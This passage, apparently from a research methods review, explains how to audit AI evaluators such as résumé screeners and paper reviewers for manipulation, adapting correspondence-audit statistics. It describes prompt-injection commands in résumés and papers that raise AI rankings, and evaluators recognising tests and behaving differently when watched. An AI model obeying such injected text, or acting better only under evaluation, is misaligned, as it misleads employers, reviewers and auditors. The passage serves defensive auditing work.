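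The value of r depends on why the two versions get different verdicts. It is high if a manipulation reliably works on certain documents and not on others, and low if verdicts on close cases vary from run to run, in which case averaging several runs removes much of the noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.70 to 0.77 between repeated runs of AI agents on the same question. At 0.75, five runs on one question are equivalent to 1.25 independent questions. But those correlations are for whether a single answer is right. A paired test subtracts one version's verdict from the other's, which removes much of what stays constant about a document, so r may be considerably lower.

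No fixed number of repeats suits every audit. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines how many times to repeat questions that ask language models to recommend brands. With 250 different questions, one or two runs were enough to measure reliably how the answers differed from question to question. With five wordings of a single question, even five runs gave poor reliability. An earlier version recommended fixed numbers of runs, based partly on synthetic data, but Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations and now recommends a pilot.

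Averaging the repeated runs of each document avoids counting them as separate documents. *scBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, ran each of 394 tasks three times, averaged the results for each task, and calculated its margin of error from the 394 averages. In a manipulation audit, the researcher would average the runs of each version of a document, subtract one average from the other, and treat the difference as one observation.

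In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains that evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether it is benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample of questions might have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

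The report is about accuracy, but the same distinction applies to manipulation. Evaluating the same 400 documents many times can show almost exactly how much a manipulation helps those 400. An organization usually wants to know how much the manipulation will help the next applicant, which requires more documents.

NIST's report also uses generalized linear mixed models to estimate how much results vary between questions and between runs of the same question. AI models averaged about 83 percent correct on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers were more consistent from run to run on the table problems, but their average performance varied more from one table problem to another. Repeating questions would therefore add more information for the fallacy problems, and new questions would add more for the table problems.

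For a paired test, such a model could take this form, where x is 1 for the manipulated version and 0 for the other:

log-odds that document i passes = a + uᵢ + (g + vᵢ)x

Here uᵢ is how easily document i passes, g is the average effect of the manipulation, and vᵢ is the difference between the effect on document i and that average. Researchers sometimes leave out vᵢ. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, gave each prompt its own baseline but not its own effect of the test conditions. If the effect varies between documents, leaving out vᵢ overstates how much evidence repeated runs provide about g.

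### Documents, manipulations and evaluators

The documents, manipulations and evaluators in an audit are separate samples, and each supports a different conclusion. The manipulations are a sample of the wordings that submitters might use, and the evaluators are a sample of the AI systems that might judge the submissions.

| A large sample of | Supports a conclusion about |
|---|---|
| Documents | The tested manipulation's effect on similar documents, with the tested evaluator |
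| Manipulations of one kind | Other wordings of that kind |
| Evaluators | Other AI systems like those tested |

Keuper's experiment on AI reviewers used 1,000 papers but only one instruction asking for high scores. It measured that instruction's effect precisely but provides little evidence about how much a different wording would change the result. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, but these may count as fewer than fourteen independent observations because several came from the same provider and may share training data and methods.

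A rough calculation shows which sample limits an audit. If researchers test every manipulation on every document with every evaluator, then, ignoring random variation between runs and interactions among the three:

(standard error)² ≈ s_D²/D + s_M²/M + s_E²/E

D, M and E are the numbers of documents, manipulations and evaluators, and each s is the standard deviation of the effect across the corresponding sample. Suppose an audit uses 400 documents, 20 manipulations and 3 evaluators, and the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across documents, 5 across manipulations and 5 across evaluators. The three terms are then 1.0, 1.25 and 8.3, and the standard error is 3.3 points. Doubling the number of documents reduces the standard error only to 3.2, whereas doubling the number of evaluators reduces it to 2.5.

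An employer that wants to know only about its own résumé screener can drop the last term, because it isn't generalizing to other systems. The standard error is then 1.5 points, and either more documents or more wordings would reduce it. If the employer also cares about only one known wording, the documents are the only remaining sample. Auditors should therefore state which conclusion they want to draw before deciding what to collect more of.

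### Supporting a claim of resistance

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that an evaluator resists manipulation. Researchers should at least report the smallest effect they could have detected, which Alseelawi and Aljumaily require for every finding of no effect. To make a stronger claim, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. In the usual version, the effect counts as smaller if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

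Suppose the margin is 3 points. In an audit of 400 documents, only the manipulated version passes in 18 pairs and only the placebo version in 14. The estimated effect is 1 point, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.3. The effect is not significant under McNemar's test, but the equivalence test fails because the effect could exceed 3 points. If the counts are 72 and 56 in an audit of 1,600 documents, the estimate is still 1 point, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 and the equivalence test succeeds. An organization worried only about undeserved passes needs to check only the upper end of the interval.

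If the manipulation has no effect and the discordant share is 8 percent, about 760 documents give an 80 percent chance of passing the test with a margin of 3 percentage points. A margin of 2 points requires about 1,700 documents.

The organization should choose the margin by how much harm it would tolerate. If 10,000 people apply and all use the manipulation, an effect of 3 percentage points means 300 additional passes. To compare a result with an earlier study, researchers sometimes use a "small telescopes" test, which sets the margin at the effect the earlier study would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, applied this test to a résumé audit that was more than twice the size of Bertrand and Mullainathan's and did not find their gap between white and Black names. Such a margin is useful for judging a replication, but if the earlier study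 was small, the margin will be wide no matter how much harm an effect of that size would do.

An evaluator can also pass an equivalence test even if the manipulation changes individual verdicts, since gains and losses can cancel out. Auditors can check for this by comparing the discordant share with the share of verdicts that differ between identical copies.

#### Planted effects

An audit might find no effect because of a fault in its procedure, such as software that removes the manipulation before the evaluator receives it. A planted effect, which is a known difference built into the data, can reveal such a fault. One method is to take a genuine qualification that the evaluator has separately been shown to reward and insert it where the manipulation would go. If the verdicts don't change, the text may not be reaching the evaluator.

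A second method tests only the statistics. The researcher takes results with no effect, changes enough verdicts at random to create a known difference, and runs the analysis as usual. For a 4-point effect in 400 pairs with a discordant share of 8 percent, the analysis should detect it in about 80 percent of simulated datasets. The planted effect should be close in size to the margin, because an audit that finds a planted effect of 40 points may still miss one of 3 points.

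#### Many comparisons

Holm's correction, which Howell and colleagues used, limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. To apply it to k tests, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/k, and report that result and all those before it. If five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, researchers would report two effects under Holm's correction and four under Benjamini-Hochberg.

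The less strict correction is suitable for choosing which manipulations to retest, while Holm's is suitable for a final claim that a particular one works. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that corrections such as Bonferroni, which compares every p-value with 0.05/k, can be too conservative when comparisons share the same items. This is the case if every manipulation uses the same documents.

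Neither correction helps to establish resistance. Both make it harder to declare an effect, which makes the favorable result, "no significant effect after correction," easier to get. To claim that an evaluator resists all 20 manipulations, an auditor has to run an equivalence test for each one, and every test has to succeed. This joint claim needs no further correction, but it does need a larger sample. If each test has an 80 percent chance of success and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. Raising that joint chance to 80 percent takes about twice as many documents.

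#### No successes at all

Sometimes a manipulation never works. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three," the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate after no successes in n independent trials is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After no successes on 400 documents, the upper bound is 0.75 percent. An auditor who submitted each document five times could lower the bound to 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent, only if the repeats were independent.

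The rule also requires trials in which success was possible. A document that already passes can't gain from manipulation, so n should include only documents that fail without it. The bound then applies to similar failing documents. If most of these are too weak to pass even with manipulation, the bound may be far too low for documents just below the pass mark.

The sample of wordings is usually much smaller than the sample of documents. If none of 20 commands works on any document, the exact one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the share of similar commands that would work is 14 percent. That bound applies to a command chosen at random, but a submitter who can test many wordings needs only one that works.

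## Realism: whether the evaluator recognises the test

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still describes only how a decision-maker treats test submissions. If an employer or an AI evaluator treats real submissions differently, even a very large audit can mislead. Labor economists faced this problem first because their audits use fictitious applicants.

### Objections to the realism of correspondence audits

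Researchers write or adapt the résumés they send, so employers may receive combinations of schools, jobs and skills that few real applicants have. Because researchers assign the names at random, an odd résumé should lower callbacks for both names. But it can also change the size of the callback gap between them, so the result may not hold for ordinary applicants.

Auditors of AI evaluators can start from real documents, as Gaebler and colleagues did with teaching applications and Keuper did with conference papers. Keita and colleagues used public résumés from a résumé-building site, which they call realistic stand-ins rather than real applications. In 2,483 of the 2,484 résumés, the placeholder "Company Name" replaced employers' names. This kept employers' reputations from affecting the results, but few real résumés omit employers' names.

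An evaluator can also perform differently on invented documents than on real ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested AI judges on real students' mathematical reasoning and on synthetic solutions, and found that the judges struggled with the students' work. In Hwang and colleagues' persuasion experiment, GPT-4o wrote the incorrect solutions, so judges might respond differently to persuasion attached to a student's own mistakes.

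Some researchers check whether synthetic documents can pass as real. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an AI judge labeled 30 real and 30 synthetic course reviews in each of three rounds. By the last round it detected none of the synthetic reviews, but it labeled only 26 of the 60 reviews correctly, which means it called 56 of the 60 real. A judge that calls nearly everything real would also miss obvious fakes, so the check needed to include some.

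Another objection is that employers may notice two similar applications and suspect a test. If a share s of employers notice and discard both, the audit understates discrimination:

measured gap = (1 − s) × true gap

With s at 10 percent, a true gap of 3.2 points would appear as 2.9. An employer who suspects a discrimination test might instead call back both applicants, which hides her usual behavior. Researchers reduce the risk by spacing applications out, as Kline, Rose and Walters did, or by sending each employer only one application. An AI evaluator without memory can't notice that two documents are similar, but a single document can still look like a test.

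Critics also point out that a callback doesn't always lead to a job. If one callback in ten led to an offer for both groups, Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates of 9.65 and 6.45 percent would become offer rates of about 0.97 and 0.65 percent. White applicants would still be about 50 percent more likely to get an offer, though the gap in percentage points would be a tenth as large. Later interviews could widen or narrow the difference, but correspondence audits can't measure this. The usual reply is that applicants who never get a callback have no chance at the later stages, so unequal treatment at the first stage matters in itself.

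### Bias that appears in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* how much the setting can affect AI evaluators. They took résumés from information technology workers, varied only the cues to race and sex, and had language models screen them. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

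The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the last three models to reason before answering removed their gaps. The gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For this condition, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected almost everyone.

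One explanation is that the models recognized the simple prompts as bias tests and behaved better, but Karvonen and Marks did not measure recognition. All the gaps favored Black and female applicants. If the models were hiding the prejudice that field experiments find among employers, realistic prompts should have produced gaps in the other direction. The instruction to accept only the top 10 percent also raised the cutoff, which can change a gap in acceptance rates even if the model rates applicants the same way. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but the bias persisted after they removed those phrases.

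Whatever the cause, an auditor who used only the simple prompt would have cleared models that were biased in a more realistic setting. Even the more realistic prompts usually lacked the detailed job description that a real screener would have. A manipulation audit could miss problems in the same way, so auditors should use the organization's actual instructions.

### Transparent and disguised tests

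*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested recognition more directly by having 14 models judge requests for financial help. In the transparent version, the models saw several requests that differed only in the claimant's name. In the disguised version, the requests also described different situations, with names and situations balanced across many prompts. When models divided $10,000 among the claimants, the gap between racial groups was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one.

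Lukk argues that models give less biased answers when a prompt is obviously an audit. However, identical requests also give a model a good reason to split the money equally, even if it doesn't suspect an audit. Lukk also found that models favored minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some groups when ranking them side by side.

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether that reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. They took 12 base documents in each field and combined each with 40 names signaling race and sex. The judges were five models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked lists of four with ties allowed. The audit took 40,726 requests, including the additional experiments.

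The ranking lists came in four types. Two repeated the same application four times, varying either the race the name signaled or an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The other two mixed applications of different quality, either with names of different races or, as a placebo, with names of the same race and sex.

The models tied every list of otherwise identical applications, including those that differed only in a hobby, and tied none of the mixed lists. So race isn't needed to explain the ties, because equal applications should get equal ranks. For the same reason, the transparent lists could not reveal a preference, and only the disguised ones provided estimates.

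Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across four groups, three fields and three formats. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The main test was whether the treatment of Black applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

### What the null results rule out

Some of the 36 differences would have been significant without the correction. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than white applicants, a difference about three standard errors from zero. In hiring, the difference was 0.047 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. The evidence fits a small ratings advantage for Black applicants better than no difference.

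Vohra and Ravikiran used planted effects and equivalence tests to establish how large an effect they could have missed. They planted differences of 0.50 and 0.25 in the triage rankings and recovered estimates of 0.48 and 0.19. For planted differences of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The analysis could therefore detect moderate effects but could not reliably detect the small ones in dispute.

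The researchers set the margins for the equivalence tests at the effects Lukk had published. The hiring ratings passed narrowly, with a bound of 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090. The hiring rankings were at first too imprecise, so the researchers added 600 lists to the original 150 after seeing the first estimate, and disclosed this. The combined data gave a bound of 0.052 positions against a margin of 0.067.

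That ranking margin came from a penalty against Asian claimants, but the test compared Black and white applicants. The test rules out a penalty of that size for Black applicants, for whom Lukk had found none, but not for Asian applicants. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects the audit would usually detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067. When the researchers reran Lukk's materials, both effects were in the published direction, but neither was significant.

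An applicant's place in the list had a clearer effect. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. That difference could be due to chance, so the audit does not establish that position matters more than identity. Auditors who put a manipulated document in a list should still rotate its position.

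The researchers also caught a mistake in one of their checks. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to receive much lower ratings than white applicants, averaging 3.01 against 3.43 under one new wording. But the schedule that assigned names had given Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. The effect disappeared once every application carried each group's names equally often.

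### Recognition depends on how researchers ask

To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had already answered, and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five options, including a test of fairness or bias, and the other was open-ended. The table shows how often the models called the request a fairness or bias test.

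| What the model had judged | Chose it from five options | Said so in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Mixed applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Mixed applications, names of one race and sex | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

The models called 70 percent of the disguised tests fairness tests when the question offered that option, and almost none when it did not. The 70 percent figure is not evidence of recognition, because the models chose the same option slightly more often for the placebo lists, which contained no racial comparison. Offering the option apparently suggested the answer. Gemini chose it for 96 percent of single applications and Claude for 10 percent.

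Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two figures as upper and lower bounds. But every request in their study was a test of some kind, so a model that misidentified the purpose of a placebo list could still have correctly identified the request as a test. Measuring recognition of tests in general would require genuine requests from everyday use. The models also answered in a separate session after the verdict, so their answers show what they can infer when asked but don't establish what influenced the verdict.

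A model's written reasoning is no more reliable as a guide. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for influences that models leave out of their reasoning and found hiring bias in favor of women in five of seven models. Gupta and colleagues describe their recognition rate of zero as a lower bound, because a judge can respond to a sentence without writing about it.

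Some researchers instead train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, each model's best probe picked out the test more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers would show one. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

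It is uncertain what such probes detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B responded mostly to the format of benchmarks. Devbunova rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, for example with multiple-choice answers, and the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. After Devbunova trained the probe on examples in which format and purpose varied independently, the figure fell to 7.2 percent.

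It is harder to tell whether AI evaluators recognise a test, because assessing other people's work is their ordinary job. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes inferring that a user intends to evaluate the model from noticing a test-like question, and warns that reasoning about a supplied answer is not in itself evidence of either. A search for words such as "grade" or "evaluate" would therefore flag an evaluator that was only doing what its operator asked.

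### Noticing a manipulation and noticing a test

In a bias audit, the evaluator's recognition of the test is only an artifact, which researchers would remove entirely if they could, because an applicant's name should not make an evaluator suspicious. A manipulation audit, however, is partly meant to test whether the evaluator notices the treatment. An evaluator that identifies a passage as an attempt at influence and disregards it has responded correctly.

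An evaluator could disregard a manipulative passage because it notices the manipulation or because it has identified the whole submission as a test. The audit would record the same result in both cases, but only an evaluator that notices the manipulation would resist a real submitter. If an auditor removed every sign of manipulation to keep the evaluator from recognising the test, the audit would no longer measure whether the evaluator can notice manipulation.

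An evaluator can also detect something that its verdict doesn't reflect. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI research auditor that correctly flagged a planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the relevant score as far as its own scoring rules required. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), AI reviewers read papers with five planted numbers that contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of these numbers, while only about one in ten reviews of the clean papers contained a matching number by coincidence. Yet scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

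*PaperAnchor* concludes that the reviewers saw the errors and barely penalized them. But some reviewers may have missed them, since a reviewer can copy a number into a summary without realizing it is wrong. Auditors should therefore record separately whether the evaluator identifies the manipulation as such and whether its verdict changes.

### Conditions that could separate the two

An audit could vary the manipulation and the signs of a test independently. The ordinary setting would use real documents and the organization's own instructions. The test-like setting would add obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names or a statement that the task is an exercise. The acceptance rates in the table are invented.

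| | Ordinary setting | Obvious test |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo text | 20% | 20% |
| Manipulation | 32% | 22% |
| Manipulation susceptibility | 12 points | 2 points |

Here the signs of a test hide 10 of the 12 points, and an auditor who used only the second setting would wrongly report that the evaluator resists manipulation. If susceptibility were the same in both settings, test recognition would be less of a concern, though it could still matter if the evaluator also recognized the ordinary setting as a test.

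This design can't fully separate the two kinds of recognition, because a manipulation may itself reveal the test. Zhang and colleagues found explicit commands in about one in 1,400 real résumés. Suppose that 1 percent of the résumés an evaluator receives come from auditors, and half of those contain a command. The odds that a résumé with a command comes from an auditor are then:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 1/1,400) ≈ 7

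That is a probability of about 88 percent. For hidden professional content, which appeared in nearly 1 percent of real résumés, the same calculation gives about 34 percent. Auditors can therefore make their tests less conspicuous by choosing manipulations that real submitters often use and by putting them in a smaller share of the test documents.

Auditors also need decoys, which are harmless documents that resemble manipulated ones, such as a security researcher's résumé that describes work on prompt injection. If the evaluator penalizes decoys as heavily as manipulated documents, it is reacting to the topic rather than to an attempt at influence.

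*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) illustrates why decoys matter. Its judges used documents' texts and a separate record to check whether the documents were current. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. Warning that the record was incomplete, or giving it less authority, led three of the four judges to catch most of these faults again, but their false alarms on decoys also returned. Without the decoys, the warning would have looked like a pure improvement. An instruction to watch for manipulation could have the same side effect. It would also change the evaluator under test, unless the organization used that instruction in practice.

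After the verdict, auditors can ask the evaluator in separate sessions whether the submission tried to influence it and whether the request was a test. They should start with open questions and include genuine submissions for comparison. The answers are only a rough guide, because the wording of the question changed them substantially in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit.

### The model and the system around it

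In most published experiments, researchers send text directly to a bare model. A deployed system may first extract text from a file, then filter it, score it and pass some cases to a person, and a manipulation has to survive each step.

In an invented example, a bare model accepts 20 percent of unchanged documents and 60 percent of manipulated ones, a gain of 40 points. The file parser drops the manipulation from 40 percent of documents, and a filter catches half of the rest. If the filter deletes the text it catches, only 30 percent of documents reach the model with the manipulation intact:

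0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

The gain falls to 12 points. If the filter rejects the whole document instead, acceptance is 26% (0.4 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%) and the gain is 6 points. Human review could reduce the gain further, unless the reviewers defer to the model's score.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that validity is a property of the judge combined with the rule that uses its score. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues give an example in *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), from a system that flags suspicious Bitcoin transactions. They switched its components off in every combination and averaged how much each one changed the chance of a flag. A fixed rule based on a wallet's risk score accounted for about 94 percent of the flagging, and a verification step canceled most of the AI judge's flags. When the researchers tested the judge alone, it followed a risk score they had inserted.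 An audit of the judge would have found a real weakness that had little influence on what the system flagged.

Chaughule and colleagues also tested RiskTagger, in which a language model grades cryptocurrency addresses for suspected money laundering. Adding false high-risk tags changed the grades of 21 of 40 addresses. Rerunning identical inputs also changed 21, so the tags had no visible effect beyond random variation. The final label changed for at most 1 address in each group of 20, because the software converted every grade into the same label. The samples were small, and the researchers used a smaller model than RiskTagger's developers did.

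How a system receives a document also matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested whole AI review systems on papers with inserted text and found that the insertions strongly influenced all of them. One system sometimes detected the insertion. The researchers attribute this partly to the system receiving images of the pages as well as the extracted text. A test that supplied only text would have missed this defense.

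Audits of deployed hiring tools predate current language models. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined two such tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. Both tools inferred applicants' personalities from résumés and online profiles. The researchers recruited 94 graduate students and submitted their résumés in several versions. Crystal sometimes gave the same résumé very different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Between the two formats, the score for one trait rose from about 30 to 60 out of 100 for some applicants and fell from about 60 to 30 for others.

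Once Humantic AI had received a document containing both an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, it returned the same personality scores for any later document with that address, even an otherwise blank one. An auditor who sent an original and a manipulated résumé under one address could therefore have received identical scores and concluded that the tool resisted manipulation. Rhea and colleagues discovered this early and removed identifying details from later submissions.

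### Access and ethics

One week into Rhea and colleagues' audit, Humantic AI's representatives worked out what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate. A company can therefore recognise a test even if its software does not detect it. The researchers declined so that they could stay independent, which meant giving up possible access to the model and its data. They had no reason to think the company changed its system in response, but could not rule it out.

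Access also required about $3,000 in memberships, and the researchers still saw only personality scores, not whom any employer hired. By contrast, an outside auditor who submits through an employer's public application page may learn the final decision but not which component made it, or whether a person took part.

Fictitious submissions to live systems can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Recruiters and volunteer reviewers spend time on them, and a fictitious applicant may take an interview slot from a real one. If an auditor uses a real person's details in a manipulated submission, a detector may mark that person as a cheat. Rhea and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and recruited volunteers. To study the link between profiles, they used only their own accounts and made-up addresses. Their caution was justified, because Humantic AI's opt-out form did not remove stored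 profiles.

A private copy of the system, supplied by its operator, avoids most of these harms. The copy must include the parser, filters and decision rules, and auditors should check that it gives ordinary documents the same results as the live system. The operator will then know about the audit and could prepare specially for it. One compromise is for the operator to approve a period of several months and a limit on the number of submissions, without learning when they will arrive or what they will contain. The auditor can withdraw each submission as soon as the verdict comes back, before anyone acts on it.

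Publishing the methods also carries a risk. Vohra and Ravikiran warn developers not to use questions about a request's purpose to train models to tell audits from real use. A model trained that way could pass later audits without becoming harder to manipulate.

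## Competition: when one submission changes another's result

The calculations for a paired test assume no interference, which means that a submission's verdict doesn't depend on the other submissions the evaluator receives. This assumption can fail when an employer with a few interview slots receives several fictitious applications, and it always fails when an AI evaluator ranks submissions against each other.

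### How fictitious applicants affect each other

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent most employers four résumés, two with Black names and two with white names. Each applicant with a Black name therefore competed with two white-named applicants and one Black-named applicant, while each applicant with a white name competed with one white-named applicant and two Black-named applicants. The two groups differed in their rivals as well as in their own names.

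Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, works out what this does to the measured gap. Suppose that a Black name changes the applicant's own chance of a callback by β and each rival's chance by δβ. If α is the callback rate without any Black names, a pair with one name of each kind gives:

- Black name: α + β
- white name: α + δβ
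- measured gap: β − δβ

If β is −5 percentage points and δ is 0.2, the audit finds a gap of −4 points. If δ is −0.2, it finds −6. A negative δ means a less favored rival leaves an interview slot free. δ can be positive if employers judge applicants partly by the rest of the pool. For example, an employer who receives several applications she considers weak may decide the advertisement attracted the wrong people and post it elsewhere.

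Researchers usually balance names within each job, so their data can't be used to measure how one applicant's name affects another applicant. Phillips used details that researchers had assigned to each résumé independently. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, an applicant's callback rate rose by 2.9 points when his own neighborhood's income was higher by a given amount, and by 4.6 points when the income of all his rivals' neighborhoods was higher by the same amount. Across seven experiments on jobs and housing, a better application helped rival applicants about 31 percent as much as it helped the applicant who sent it. Applicants may displace each other only weakly in audits because fictitious applicants never take up their interviews, which frees the slots for others.

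If names affect rivals in the same proportion, most audits understate racial discrimination. The published version of the paper, Phillips (2019), estimates that adjusting for the pool raises measured discrimination by 30 percent on average. But Phillips' housing experiment suggests the opposite. Black names lowered the response rate by 6.7 points where names were balanced within each apartment and by 3.1 points where they were assigned independently, though this difference could be due to chance. Directly measuring how an applicant's race affects rivals would take about 100,000 applications. So the evidence that applicants affect each other is stronger than the evidence on how this changes the racial gap.

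Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application per job, or by randomizing the name on each application independently. Either choice gives up some of the precision gained from matching.

### The average employer and the marginal one

Heckman objects that audits measure how the average employer behaves, while the level of discrimination in the market depends on the marginal employer. Neumark (2018), in *Experimental Research on Labor Market Discrimination*, explains the point with the economist Gary Becker's model, in which only some employers dislike hiring Black workers. Suppose 30 of 100 equally large employers refuse to hire Black workers, who make up 12 percent of the workforce. The other 70 can employ all of them, so the model predicts that competition for workers will keep Black and white wages equal, even though an audit would correctly find that 30 percent of employers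 discriminate.

The usual reply is that the treatment of individual applicants matters in itself. Neumark notes that refusing to hire someone because of race is illegal whatever happens to wages. The model also assumes that workers can find the fair employers without spending time or money. In models where job search takes time or money, employers who refuse to hire Black workers can lower Black wages, however few those employers are. Even if wages stayed equal in the example, a Black applicant who applied at random would need about 1.4 times as many applications as a white applicant to get the same number of offers.

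An average also doesn't show how much employers differ. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) develops methods for estimating this variation and the share of jobs that discriminate illegally. The number of applications sent to each job limits what these methods can estimate. Researchers who want to study individual employers therefore have a reason to send several applications to each job, even though sending only one would avoid spillovers between them.

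Discrimination does less harm when applicants can go to employers who treat them fairly, but a choice of evaluators makes manipulation more harmful, because submitters can seek out the most susceptible one, just as they can choose the most effective wording. An author who resubmits after every rejection will eventually reach a journal where the manipulation works, if there is one.

### Ten résumés in one ranking

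*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation under direct competition. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job that required five years of experience. The models could not declare ties, and the order of the résumés changed randomly each round. In the equal pool, every applicant had five years of experience. In the mixed pool, half had five years and half had ten.

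The researchers added one of two short texts to a résumé, either general praise of the candidate or a command about how to rate them. Neither text mentioned a new qualification. The table shows how many places a résumé gained on average when it was the only one containing the text. The figures in brackets are the share of rounds in which its rank improved.

| Manipulated résumé | Model | Praise | Command |
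|---|---|---|---|
| Any, equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| Any, equal pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Stronger, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| Stronger, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Weaker, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Weaker, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The average rank among ten résumés is 5.5, so a résumé in the equal pool can gain at most 4.5 places on average. Both texts produced gains close to this limit with DeepSeek. But the original order of equally qualified applicants was arbitrary, so even a slight preference could have moved a résumé to the top. Baxi and colleagues also had no placebo text, so some of the gain may come from adding a line, regardless of what it says.

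They conclude that differences in quality weaken manipulation on average, though weaker applicants occasionally outrank stronger ones. The results for commands given to DeepSeek are worse than this suggests. The average rank of the five weaker résumés can't be worse than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the manipulated one first or second on average, ahead of nearly all the stronger applicants. The stronger résumés gained less because they were already near the top.

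### Why the gains shrink as more applicants manipulate

Baxi and colleagues then added the text to several résumés in the same pool. In the equal pool, DeepSeek's average gains fell steadily as more résumés contained the text, and the share that improved approached zero once about eight of the ten contained it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline for commands but responded little to praise, however many résumés contained it. In the mixed pool, where only stronger or only weaker résumés contained the text, the gains also shrank as more résumés in that group contained it.

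Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a ranking has only one first place. Suppose an evaluator puts every manipulated résumé above every other one and otherwise ranks at random. If k of the ten applicants manipulate, they share the top k places, so:

- average rank of manipulated résumés = (k + 1)/2
- gain compared with no manipulation = 5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

| Applicants who manipulate | Their average rank | Average rank of the others | Gain compared with no manipulation | Gain compared with abstaining |
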